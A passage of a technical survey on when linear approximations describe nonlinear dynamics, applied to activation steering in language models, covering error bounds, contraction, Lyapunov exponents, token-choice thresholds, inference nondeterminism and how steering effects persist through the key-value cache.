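The bound on $r_t$ holds only while the deviation stays in the region where $L$ is valid, but whether it stays there depends on the remainders. Buerger and Cannon (2025), in *Safe adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes*, avoid this circularity by choosing the region first. Their controller linearizes around a predicted path and accepts only plans that keep every possible deviation inside the region. It then treats the worst remainder in that region as another disturbance, alongside noise and errors in the model's parameters.

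### A map with one number

The following map has a single number as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \frac{L}{2}\,x_t^2 + u, \qquad a = 0.9,\quad L = 0.2$$

A system that starts at 0 stays there without a push. With 0 as the operating point, $x_t$ is the deviation, $a$ is the Jacobian, and $0.1\,x_t^2$ is the remainder.

The linear model predicts that every deviation shrinks by 10% per step. In fact, each step multiplies the deviation $x_t$ by $0.9 + 0.1\,x_t$. Positive deviations below 1.0 therefore shrink toward zero, a deviation of exactly 1.0 stays constant, and larger ones grow without limit.

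Now add a constant push, as a fixed steering vector does. The linear model settles at $u/(1-a)$, which is 0.20 for a push of 0.02. The true resting point solves $0.1x^2 - 0.1x + 0.02 = 0$, and the stable solution is about 0.276. At that point each step adds a remainder of only 0.0076, but the map carries 90% of each old error forward, so the remainders pile up to ten times that amount. If the push exceeds

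$$u_{\max} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2L} = 0.025$$

the equation has no solution and the state never comes to rest. The linear model still predicts a resting point for every push.

| Step | Linear, push 0.02 | True, push 0.02 | Linear, push 0.03 | True, push 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.208 |
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.316 |
| 30 | 0.192 | 0.229 | 0.287 | 0.389 |
| Long run | 0.200 | 0.276 | 0.300 | no limit |

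The linear prediction stays within 5% of the true value for 11 steps with the smaller push and 9 steps with the larger one. These horizons are similar even though one system settles and the other passes 1.0 after about 103 steps and then grows faster and faster. A good match over the first ten steps is therefore no evidence that the system will settle where the linear model predicts.

### Bounding the accumulated error

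In practice nobody knows the remainders exactly, so the theory works with upper limits. Over one step, the gap $E_t$ between the true and the predicted path changes for two reasons. The system stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, the largest norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the region, and the linearization adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$. Repeating this gives a discrete form of Grönwall's inequality:

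$$E_{t+1} \le \Lambda E_t + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_T \le \Lambda^T E_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{\Lambda^T - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

If $\Lambda$ is below one, the total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\Lambda)$, however long the system runs. If $\Lambda$ equals one, the error can grow by $\varepsilon$ at every step, so the bound after $T$ steps is $\varepsilon T$. If $\Lambda$ is above one, the bound grows exponentially with $T$.

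In the scalar map with a push of 0.02, both paths stay between 0 and 0.3. The slope there is at most 0.96, and the linear path never exceeds 0.2, so each step adds an error of at most 0.004. This bounds the accumulated error by $0.004/(1 - 0.96) = 0.10$, not far above the true error of 0.076. But if we know only that the state lies between 0 and 1, we have to use the largest slope on that interval, 1.1. The bound then grows exponentially and exceeds 1, the width of the interval, at step 35.

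Kuznetsov (2008), in *Stability and Oscillations of Dynamical Systems*, proves a version for remainders that grow with the deviation. In its simplest form, if every step shrinks deviations by a factor $p$ and the remainder is at most $\kappa$ times the deviation, then

$$\|e_t\| \le (p + \kappa)^t\,\|e_0\|$$

For deviations of at most $m$ in the scalar map, $p$ is 0.9 and $\kappa$ is $0.1\,m$, so the bound guarantees decay for every $m$ below 1.0. Positive deviations stop decaying at exactly 1.0. The bound is tight in one dimension, but in high dimensions it is usually much stricter than necessary because the norms ignore direction.

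### Contraction

A system contracts in a region if nearby trajectories anywhere in the region move closer together at every step. The simplest test is whether the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, stays below a fixed number less than one. The usual linearization takes the Jacobian at one point or along one path, but *Analytical SLAM Without Linearization* (2015) points out that the contraction theory Lohmiller and Slotine published in 1998 requires it at all points.

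Contraction is defined for infinitesimally close trajectories, but it also applies to trajectories that start far apart. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010) explains this by connecting the two starting points with a chain of neighbouring trajectories. If every link gets shorter, so does the whole chain. The chain has to stay inside the contracting region, which is why proofs usually assume that the region is convex.

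The slope of the scalar map is $0.9 + 0.2x$, which reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$. For positive $x$, the map contracts only below 0.5, although every deviation below 1.0 eventually dies out. Two trajectories that start at 0.8 and 0.9 both converge to zero, but the distance between them grows from 0.100 to 0.107 in the first step. Contraction is therefore a stricter requirement than convergence to a resting point. Failure under a constant push also occurs at the edge of the contracting region. As the push approaches 0.025, the true resting point moves towards 0.5, where it disappears.

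With more than one dimension, the result depends on how one measures distance. Take the Jacobian

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated multiplication by $A$ eventually shrinks every vector to zero. But in the first step it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(2,\ 0.5)$, which is twice as long. If one measures the second coordinate in units a tenth as large, so that it counts ten times as much, the largest singular value falls from 2.12 to 0.61, and the system contracts. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* gives the general condition for discrete steps, which allows a different change of units $\Theta_t$ at each step:

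$$\sigma_{\max}\big(\Theta_{t+1}\,J_t\,\Theta_t^{-1}\big) < 1$$

A contraction proof can use rescaled units if the scaling stays within fixed limits and the inequality holds by a fixed margin. Measured in the original units, a steering effect could still double over a few steps before it fades.

When the Jacobian changes from step to step, checking that each one has small eigenvalues does not show that errors will fade along a rollout. Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, as are those of its transpose, but if the system alternates between the two matrices, some deviations grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Kuznetsov discusses a continuous-time example by Nemytskii and Vinograd in which both eigenvalues equal −1 at every moment, which would mean decay if the matrix were constant, but a solution grows exponentially.

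In linearized steering, contraction limits the accumulated error to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\Lambda)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error added at each step and $\Lambda$ is the contraction factor. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) describes a similar result for systems that follow a moving target under disturbances, with an explicit exponential bound on the tracking error. At a contraction factor of 0.99, the accumulated error can still be a hundred times the error of one step.

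### Growth rates and the horizon

Many systems shrink some differences and magnify others, or do one at some steps and the other later. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate over an infinitely long run:

$$\lambda = \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\big\|J_{T-1}\cdots J_0\big\|$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow by an average factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step. In the scalar map without a push, the exponent is $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ for a system at rest at 0 and $\ln 1.1 = 0.095$ for one balanced at 1. The exponent cannot exceed $\ln\Lambda$. Contraction limits the growth rate at every step, but the exponent is an average over time, so a system with a negative exponent can still magnify errors for long stretches.

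If an initial error $E_0$ grows at the rate $\lambda$, it reaches a tolerance after about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\text{tolerance}}{E_0}$$

steps. With $a = 1.1$ and the quadratic term dropped, an error of 0.01 reaches 1 in about 48 steps. If the quadratic term stays in, it takes only 42, because the map stretches larger errors more. The horizon depends only weakly on the initial error. Making the initial error ten times smaller buys just 24 more steps, whereas halving the growth rate doubles the horizon.

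This estimate counts one error at the start. A linearization adds a new one at every step, and Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks*, derive a horizon that includes them:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{(e^{\lambda}-1)\cdot\text{tolerance}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If each step adds an error of 0.01 and existing error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the total reaches 1 after about 25 steps. A single initial error of 0.01 would take about 48 steps to grow that large. Abbajee and colleagues call this kind of estimate a calibrated heuristic, not a proven limit, because the growth at individual steps can differ from the average.

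### Worst-case bounds against measured errors

Abbajee and colleagues compared such bounds with measured errors in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. They trained each network to predict one step of a chaotic system and then let it run on its own predictions. The systems were the one-dimensional logistic map, the two-dimensional Hénon map, and the three-dimensional Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection. These errors come from an imperfect learned model rather than a linearization, but they accumulate by the same recursion.

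A global bound uses the largest stretch anywhere in the region, and a local bound uses the Jacobians between the true and predicted states at each step. A bound becomes useless once it exceeds the diameter of the region, because no error can be larger than that.

| System | Largest growth factor per step | Average growth factor per step | Last step with a useful global bound | Last step with a useful local bound | Step at which the measured error reached 10% of the diameter |
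|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 4.1 | 1.63 | 12 | 27 | 32 |
| Hénon map | 4.1 | 1.53 | 16 | 29 | 55 |
| Lorenz system | 4.9 | 1.09 | 8 | 26 | 115 |

For each system, the table shows the network with the longest measured horizon out of 50, so the last column is a best case. Still, the gap is large. In the Lorenz system, the global bound was useless after 8 steps, while the typical error stayed below a tenth of the diameter for more than 100 steps. The bounds held in all of about 3.5 million checks across all networks. When the researchers deliberately made the constants too small, 91% of the checks failed, so the test could detect a wrong bound.

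Using local Jacobians helps, but not enough to make the bound accurate. At step 10, the local bound was 16 to 94 times the median error, depending on the system. The horizon estimate based on the Lyapunov exponent came much closer, although it guarantees nothing. With the median one-step error as $\varepsilon$, it predicted the measured horizons to within 25%. With the largest one-step error as $\varepsilon$, the estimate was too short by a factor of 3.5 for the Lorenz system, where that error was about 200 times the median. A proven bound is looser because it has to assume the worst error and the worst growth at every step, and the two rarely occur together in real trajectories.

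Local bounds can be tight when feedback keeps the deviations small. Fang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated satellite that had to turn to a given orientation despite disturbances. For each step, they computed a set that is certain to contain the true state. When they bounded the curvature only near the planned path, these sets were on average 20% narrower than with one bound for the whole state space. They were only 4% wider than sets that ignored the linearization error. The linearization error therefore hardly mattered in this task, but a global bound would have made it look larger.

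A model with a small one-step error can still forecast poorly over many steps. Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, trained forecasting models on chaotic systems and measured the forecast horizon, the first time at which a model running on its own output strays from the true path by more than a set threshold. Adding past states to a model's inputs reduced its one-step error but lengthened the horizon only if the model also had enough nonlinear terms to represent the system. A linear model with many past states can predict the next point of a smooth curve very well without learning the rule that generates the curve. The same could happen with a linear model of a language model's activations if researchers fit it to recorded rollouts and test it only one token ahead.

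Another approach is to enlarge the linear model. Carleman linearization adds powers of the state as extra variables and drops those above a chosen degree. In the scalar map with a push of 0.02, tracking both $x$ and $x^2$ moves the predicted resting point from 0.20 to 0.25, closer to the true 0.276. *New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (Boreale and Collodi, 2026) proves error bounds for this method in continuous time. The bounds hold up to a stated time and require a limit on how far the true trajectory can travel before then. They are tighter when the linear part of the system is contracting. Because the larger model is still linear, it can predict a resting point that doesn't exist. With a push of 0.03, the two-variable version predicts one at 0.43, although the true map has none.

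### What theorems about fixed points guarantee

Two classical theorems about fixed points are the usual justification for studying a nonlinear system through its linearization. A fixed point is a state $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = x^*$.

Lyapunov's indirect method tests whether the fixed point is stable. If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at $x^*$ have absolute values below one, every sufficiently small deviation decays exponentially. If at least one has an absolute value above one, the fixed point is unstable. If the largest absolute value is exactly one, the linearization does not determine stability.

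The Hartman-Grobman theorem gives a fuller picture of the motion near the fixed point. It requires that $f$ is smooth with a smooth inverse near $x^*$ and that no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly one. Then some neighbourhood of $x^*$ has a continuous and invertible change of coordinates $\phi$, with $\phi(x^*) = 0$, that turns the nonlinear map into the linear one:

$$\phi\big(f(x)\big) = J\,\phi(x)$$

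Neither theorem gives the size of the neighbourhood. In the scalar map without a push, the eigenvalue at 0 is 0.9 whatever the curvature $L$, so both theorems give the same answer for $L = 0.2$ and $L = 20$. But positive deviations up to 1.0 die out when $L = 0.2$, and only those up to 0.01 die out when $L = 20$. The largest push that still allows a resting point also falls, from 0.025 to 0.00025.

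These theorems also don't guarantee accurate numbers inside the neighbourhood, because $\phi$ can stretch distances. If the scalar map with $L = 0.2$ starts at 0.9, the linear model correctly predicts that the deviation will die out, but it predicts 0.31 at step 10, when the true value is 0.77. For a steering method, the theorems support a claim about stability near a fixed point, but not one about a particular steering strength or number of tokens.

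### The Perron effect

When the system moves along a path instead of resting at a fixed point, its linearization changes with time. It is tempting to replace the eigenvalue test with the Lyapunov exponent and call the path stable if the exponent is negative. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that this works if the linearization is regular, a technical condition on its long-run growth rates that all systems with constant or periodic coefficients meet. In 1930 Oskar Perron showed that it can fail otherwise. Kuznetsov gives a version with discrete steps:

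$$x_{t+1} = e^{-b/2}x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = \frac{g_{t+1}}{g_t}\,y_t + x_t^2, \qquad g_t = e^{(t+1)\sin\ln(t+1)\,-\,b\,t}$$

The constant $b$ lies between 1 and about 1.02. The linearization at zero drops $x_t^2$, and its solutions are multiples of $e^{-bt/2}$ and $g_t$. Their exponents, $-b/2$ and $1-b$, are both negative. For $b = 1.01$ they are −0.505 and −0.01, so in the linear model all deviations die out. But in the full system with the same $b$, $y_t$ has an exponent of at least 0.011 whenever $x_0$ is not zero, however small. Almost every solution that starts near zero eventually moves away from it.

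The factor $g_t$ alternates between phases of decay and growth, each much longer than the one before. In the linear model, a deviation that starts at step 0 passes through decay before it reaches growth, and on average it shrinks. The nonlinear term $x_t^2$ keeps adding tiny new deviations, and those added at the end of a decay phase go through the next growth phase without having shrunk first.

For a shorter example, suppose a system halves deviations for ten steps and then multiplies them by 1.9 for ten steps. An initial deviation of 1 ends at 0.6, but a remainder that enters after step 10 grows about 600-fold. If this pattern repeated, very small deviations would still die out, because periodic systems are regular. Over twenty steps, though, a linear model that tracks only the initial deviation would miss most of the error.

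The reverse can also happen, as in systems Kuznetsov constructs where the linearization has a positive exponent but the true solution decays. In one dimension, a negative exponent guarantees stability, so Perron's original effect cannot occur in the scalar map.

What rules the effect out is a limit on growth that does not depend on when a deviation starts. Kuznetsov states the relevant condition in terms of the product of Jacobians from step $s$ to step $t$:

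$$\|J_{t-1}\cdots J_s\| \le C\,e^{-\alpha(t-s)+\gamma s}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the decay rate, and $\gamma$ measures how much worse the bound gets for deviations that start later. With a quadratic remainder, small deviations die out if $\alpha$ is greater than $\gamma$. Under uniform contraction, $\gamma$ is zero, so any positive decay rate is enough, and the same bound holds along all neighbouring paths. Kuznetsov proves that solutions starting in an open set are stable if the linearizations along all of them share a common bound. In Perron's example, no neighbourhood of zero has such a bound, because the linearizations along paths arbitrarily close to zero have positive exponents.

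How much the Perron effect matters in practice is uncertain. *Differences and similarities in the analysis of Lorenz, Chen, and Lu systems* (2014) notes that, by the Oseledets theorem, almost all linearizations of a system, with respect to an invariant measure, are regular. An invariant measure describes how often the system visits each part of its state space in the long run. A fixed rule that keeps returning to the same states would therefore rarely show the effect. A rollout whose state grows with every token has no obvious invariant measure, so the theorem does not automatically rule out the effect there.

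### Conditions for a language model

A model's layers are smooth, and there is a fixed number of them, so the error recursion applies directly from layer to layer. Results about infinitely long runs have little meaning over 24 layers. If each layer stretched errors by 10%, the whole stack would magnify them about tenfold, but 500 tokens at the same rate would multiply them by more than $10^{20}$. The conditions are therefore much more demanding along the text:

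- Each step is a smooth function of the state, which ordinary generation violates when it draws a discrete token.
- The state includes everything that later steps read. For a language model this means the key-value cache as well as the current activation, and the definition of distance has to cope with a cache that gets longer.
- The operating path is a rollout of the unsteered model, and the steered rollout stays close enough for one curvature bound to cover both.
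- The prediction counts a steering vector as a new push at every steered token, not as one deviation at the start.
- For a ceiling on the accumulated error, the Jacobians contract by a fixed margin at every step, in units that stay within fixed limits. Since a layer's Jacobian is the identity plus a correction, this does not follow from the architecture.
- For a horizon estimate from a Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate over the tokens in question is close to the long-run average.
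- For Lyapunov's indirect method and the Hartman-Grobman theorem, the system has a fixed point, and the deviation lies in a neighbourhood whose size someone has established separately.

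## How the effect of a push reaches later tokens

A push at one token changes the keys and values that the model caches for it, and later tokens attend to those entries. The push can also change which token the model picks next, and the model then continues from different text. The cached entries vary smoothly with the strength of the push, while the choice of token changes abruptly. An effect that outlasts the steering, such as the one Zhu and Zhu found, could come from either route.

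### The cache route and the token route

Suppose an operator adds a vector after layer 12 while the model processes one token. That token's keys and values in the layers up to 12 stay the same, and those in the layers above change. When the model processes a later token $t$, the weighted average of cached values in each upper layer changes, to first order, by

$$\delta o_t = \sum_i a_{ti}\,\delta v_i + \sum_i \delta a_{ti}\,v_i$$

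where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$ and $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to it. Altered values act through the left sum, and altered keys change the weights in the right sum. The analysis in *Chaos in reason* shows that the left sum can amplify a disturbance only as far as the layer's fixed weight matrices allow. Any amplification that depends on the model's current state comes from the weights. The later token's own cached entries then change too, in the layers above, so the effect can spread from there.

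These operations are all smooth in a dense model, which runs each token through all of its weights. Jones notes an exception for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The output of these models can jump where the selection changes.

*Chaos in reason* also tested whether attention carries disturbances to later tokens. It added a tiny random disturbance to the prompt of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, limited attention to a window of the most recent tokens, and counted the tokens until the disturbed and undisturbed rollouts first differed. The rollouts never differed when each token could attend only to itself. With very small windows, they differed almost at once. With medium windows, they never differed, apparently because the disturbed prompt left the window before any token changed. With large windows, they differed, but later than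 with very small ones.

When the push changes the chosen token, a different embedding enters the first layer, so the keys and values at that position change in every layer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore compares greedy rollouts by the position of the first token where they differ, and treats them as separate texts after that point.

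### When greedy text changes

Under greedy decoding, the text stays the same until a push closes the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose that after "The package weighs two" the logit of "kilograms" is 0.6 higher than that of "pounds", and that each unit of steering strength $c$ closes this gap by 1.5:

$$m(c) = 0.6 - 1.5\,c$$

The margin $m$ reaches zero at a strength of 0.4. If no other token has a noticeable probability and the temperature is 1, the result is:

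| Strength | Margin | Greedy choice | Probability of "pounds" when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | kilograms | 35.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | kilograms | 42.6% |
| 0.39 | 0.015 | kilograms | 49.6% |
| 0.41 | −0.015 | pounds | 50.4% |
| 0.60 | −0.300 | pounds | 57.4% |

Between strengths of 0.39 and 0.41, the sampling probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the greedy text changes completely. The logits in this example are exactly linear, so a failed linearization can't be the cause. In a rollout, each position has its own margin $m_t$ and rate $s_t$ at which the push closes that margin. The greedy text first changes at the first position where the strength $c$ exceeds $m_t/s_t$. The derivative of greedy text with respect to strength is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

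Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured the margin between the top two logits in Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The median margin was 3.12, but 8.1% of positions had a margin of 0.25 or less, and 1.5% were exact ties. An answer of 125 tokens, the average length in their data, would have about ten positions with a margin of 0.25 or less. So even a push that changes the margin by only 0.25 has several chances per answer to change the text.

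### Measured divergence of rollouts

Khan and Kumar R studied rounding errors, which disturb a model much as a tiny random push would. Processing several tokens in one pass, adding padding to the prompt, or running several prompts together should give identical text in exact arithmetic, but on a real chip these changes alter the last digits of the results. Within 128 greedy tokens, processing up to five tokens per pass changed 60% of answers, padding changed 68%, and running four prompts together changed 69%. Among the answers that changed, the median position of the first different token was between 34 and 62. Repeating the original procedure changed no answers. All 296 first differences occurred where the original margin was at most 0.375.

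Larger models behave similarly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compared runs with different batch sizes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The runs disagreed on about 2% of first tokens and 25% of tokens at position 20.

Smaller rounding errors cause fewer and later differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's greedy answers to mathematics problems diverged with a 16-bit number format (BF16), but only 2.2% with a 32-bit one. Precision can help this much because a small disturbance changes a token only where the top two candidates are nearly tied. If the disturbance stays about the same size until a token changes, the share of positions it can flip is roughly proportional to that size, so halving it about doubles the number of tokens before the first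 change. If the disturbance grew exponentially, halving it would only delay that change by a fixed number of tokens.

An exponential curve also explained little of how the disturbed rollouts in *Chaos in reason* diverged. In about 90% of pairs, the distance jumped at the first different token. The paper concludes that it could not reliably estimate a Lyapunov exponent and suggests using the number of tokens before the first difference instead. A linear model described disturbances this small well across the layers of a single pass, though not across the generated text. The size of the disturbance in the middle of the network was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 would mean exact proportionality.

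Jones did measure positive Lyapunov exponents, in the smooth loop that feeds back an average of token vectors instead of a sampled token. The derivative of one step is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim p}(e_y)\;J$$

where $e_y$ is the vector of token $y$, $p$ is the next-token distribution and $J$ is the Jacobian of the network from its input to its final activation. This form holds for models that use the same matrix to read and to output tokens. The covariance of the token vectors is close to zero when one token dominates and large when several compete. Near-ties therefore amplify small differences in the smooth loop too. In one closely scanned range of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings were chaotic. Changing only how the computer grouped its runs altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Since the context in this loop doesn't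 grow, its exponents say little about how fast ordinary rollouts separate.

Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, appears to find the opposite in ordinary generation. Nine models wrote 1,000 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, and Horváth measured the distance between the activations of different rollouts every ten tokens. The distances fell at first and then fluctuated around a level above zero. Horváth fitted the rule

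$$d_{t+1} = \lambda\,d_t + \epsilon$$

and found average values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.81 in the six models summarized by temperature range, which looks like contraction. But these rollouts started from different prompts, so the initial fall shows that unrelated texts become somewhat more alike, and not that a small push dies out. Horváth also warns that the fitted $\lambda$ mostly reflects fluctuations around the final level. A second test, which swapped two words of the prompt, gave negative Lyapunov-like values. The calculation subtracts the fitted $\epsilon$ from each distance first, which pushes the result towards negative values.

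### What stays smooth

Sampled behaviour can vary smoothly on average even though each text is made of discrete tokens. Let $B(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a finished text $y$, such as a classifier's rating of how polite it is. The expected score at steering strength $c$ is

$$\bar B(c) = \sum_y p_c(y)\,B(y), \qquad p_c(y) = \prod_t p_c(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

With a limit on length, the sum has finitely many terms, and in a dense model each probability is a product of smooth functions of $c$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Applying this to every term gives the score-function identity:

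$$\frac{d\bar B}{dc} = \mathbb{E}\big[B(y)\,S(y)\big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_t \frac{d}{dc}\log p_c(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \frac1T\sum_t\Big(\dot z_{y_t} - \sum_{y'} p_c(y'\mid y_{<t})\,\dot z_{y'}\Big)$$

$\dot z_y$ is the rate at which the logit of token $y$ changes with strength while the preceding text stays fixed. It includes the effects of both the push at the current token and the altered cache entries from earlier tokens. The token route enters through the expectation, because $S$ measures how quickly each complete text becomes more or less likely. The average of $S$ is zero, so the derivative is the covariance of $B$ and $S$. Steering raises the expected score if the texts it makes more likely tend to score higher.

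In the example with kilograms and pounds, suppose texts with "pounds" score 1 and all others score 0. At zero strength, the expected score is 0.354. For "pounds", $S$ is $1.5 \times 0.646 = 0.97$, so the derivative of the expected score is $0.354 \times 0.97 = 0.34$. At a strength of 0.4, the linear prediction is 0.49 and the true value is 0.50.

Long texts make this derivative hard to estimate. The terms of $S$ have mean zero given the preceding text, so their variances add. If each of 400 tokens contributes a term with a standard deviation of 0.5, $S$ has a standard deviation of 10. Estimating the derivative to within a standard error of 0.1 could then take up to 2,500 rollouts, even after subtracting 0.5 from $B$ to reduce the noise. The general upper bound on the second derivative also grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the guaranteed valid range can shrink. Common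 sampling rules can also break the smoothness. For example, top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, makes the probabilities jump when a token enters or leaves that group.

### How long steered and unsteered rollouts can agree

A linearization along the unsteered rollout describes the steered one only while both contain the same tokens. How long that can last depends on the total variation distance between their next-token distributions:

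$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

If two tokens are equally likely and no others matter, closing or opening the logit gap by 0.08 produces a distance of 0.02.

A coupling generates both rollouts from shared randomness so that they agree as often as possible. At a single step, the best coupling makes them pick the same token with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$. If the distance is 0.02 at every step, the probability that 100 tokens in a row agree is

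$$(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

The probability that the two rollouts are still identical falls below one half after 35 tokens and is about 0.00004 after 500. These are the highest probabilities possible when both rollouts draw one token at a time. A coupling that chose two complete texts at once could sometimes do better, but a model that writes token by token cannot look ahead in this way. For example, given two sequences of 100 coin flips, one with a 50% chance of heads on each flip and the other with 52%, such a coupling could make them identical about 84% of the time.

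Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues generated such pairs from real models in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Their method adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling if the random numbers are suitably distributed. They inferred which random numbers could have produced an original sentence and reused them in the altered model. For each altered model they used 500 sentences that began with five words from Wikipedia and continued for up to 25 tokens. The alterations included steering towards honesty and steering a model's representation of gender, neither of which should matter for most of these sentences. The continuations still changed considerably, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to small differences in token choice that accumulate quickly.

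The wording of a text can change while the behaviour stays the same. At a distance of 0.02 per step, the expected score over 100 tokens can differ by anything from 0 to 0.87, depending on whether the changed tokens matter for $B$. When rounding errors changed the explanations in Khan and Kumar R's multiple-choice tests, the stated answer changed in only 2 of the 192 cases where both texts gave one. The sample was small and the questions were short. Early differences can matter more on long reasoning problems, and Khan and Kumar R cite earlier work in which rounding changed a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%.

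### Replaying the same text to isolate the cache

To measure how much of steering's effect reaches later tokens through the cache, a researcher can run one fixed text through the model twice, with and without steering, and compare the probabilities at each position. Both runs contain the same tokens, so any difference at a position that isn't itself steered must come through the cache. Comparing the texts of steered and unsteered rollouts can't separate this effect from the effect of having generated different tokens. The method works best when only a few tokens are steered, because steering every token would leave no position where the cache is the only source of difference.

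Khan and Kumar R replayed text in this way to study rounding errors. Errors in the cache alone changed the most likely token at 42 of 5,253 positions, about as many as errors in the current pass alone (40). They also tried to repair the cache during generation. Without repair, 58% of answers differed from the original. Recomputing the last 16 cache entries before each uncertain choice reduced this to 32%, and recomputing all entries for the generated text reduced it to zero. This suggests that errors more than 16 tokens back still affected later choices.

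Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, applied the replay test to steering. VERS shortens the output of reasoning models by steering them away from rechecking their work. Vitenko trained one model to describe activations of Qwen3-1.7B in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict an ordinary next step, then turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The average difference between these activations is the fixed steering direction. During generation, VERS adds this direction at layer 20, only at paragraph breaks, scaled to the length of the activation. On the full GSM8K test of school mathematics, this reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across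 four model sizes.

An earlier version, with a direction built from 297 solutions, steered at every paragraph break on 120 questions, about 36 times per answer. Vitenko checked whether the effect faded or the repeated edits damaged the text by counting the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait":

| Position of paragraph | No steering | Steering | Random vector of equal length |
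|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade through the 50th paragraph. Repetition decreased over the steered answers and paragraph length stayed about the same, so the edits did not seem to damage the text. But the model received a new push at every paragraph break, so the result shows that repeated steering kept working and doesn't establish that one push had a lasting effect. The count also covers only English expressions of doubt, so it would miss any doubt expressed in Chinese. On competition problems, the steered model switched to Chinese in 37% of rollouts.

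For the replay, Vitenko used 789 other steered answers to hard questions, with 1.93 million tokens. About 1% of these tokens came directly after a steered paragraph break, and there the push changed the probability of the written token by a median factor of 793. The push could affect the remaining tokens only through the cache. For them the median factor was 1.00, 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 exceeded 10. VERS therefore seems to work mainly by changing the first token of a paragraph, which then influences later tokens as part of the text. However, even cache effects between 0.8 and 1.2 could change the exact wording of a long answer.

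Vitenko suggests that the edits may not build up because steering changes only about 3% to 5% of tokens. That share comes from the test with 120 questions; in the replay, only about 1% of tokens followed an edit. As a contrast, Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. The explanation is plausible, but Vitenko did not test it by varying the share of edited tokens. The effect also depends on how strongly later tokens attend to the edited positions, so a few edited tokens could have a large effect and many could have almost none.

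In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect through the cache when they steered a whole turn of a conversation. They fixed the text of the first turn and pushed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept, such as death or bread, in 22 of its 64 layers while it processed that text. Then they removed the push and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. If the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect this, steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, steering raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In a related test, the model's late layers usually identified some concepts correctly, including programming and death, but never cats or bread.

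Information about a push can thus stay in the cache with little effect on the output until later text makes it relevant. An average over ordinary solutions, like the one in the VERS replay, could miss this delayed effect. The experiments also differ in model size and in how many tokens and layers they steered, so they don't show which of these differences matters most.

Some methods deliberately steer through the cache. Belitsky and colleagues add vectors once to the cached keys and values of selected tokens to make a model's reasoning more structured. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changes only the cached values and reports that changing them in the middle third of the layers, 12 of 36 in one model, worked as well as changing them in all layers. Neither method pushes later tokens directly, so any effect on the answer must start in the cache, although it can continue through the tokens the model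 then picks.

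## Whether one Jacobian can serve many contexts

A Jacobian describes the model at one state, and every new token creates another state. An operator who computes the Jacobian once and keeps using it is betting that the later Jacobians are nearly the same. Suppose the operator computed $J_0$ on some earlier text and now applies a push $\delta$ at token $t$, where the true Jacobian is $J_t$. The error in the predicted response is

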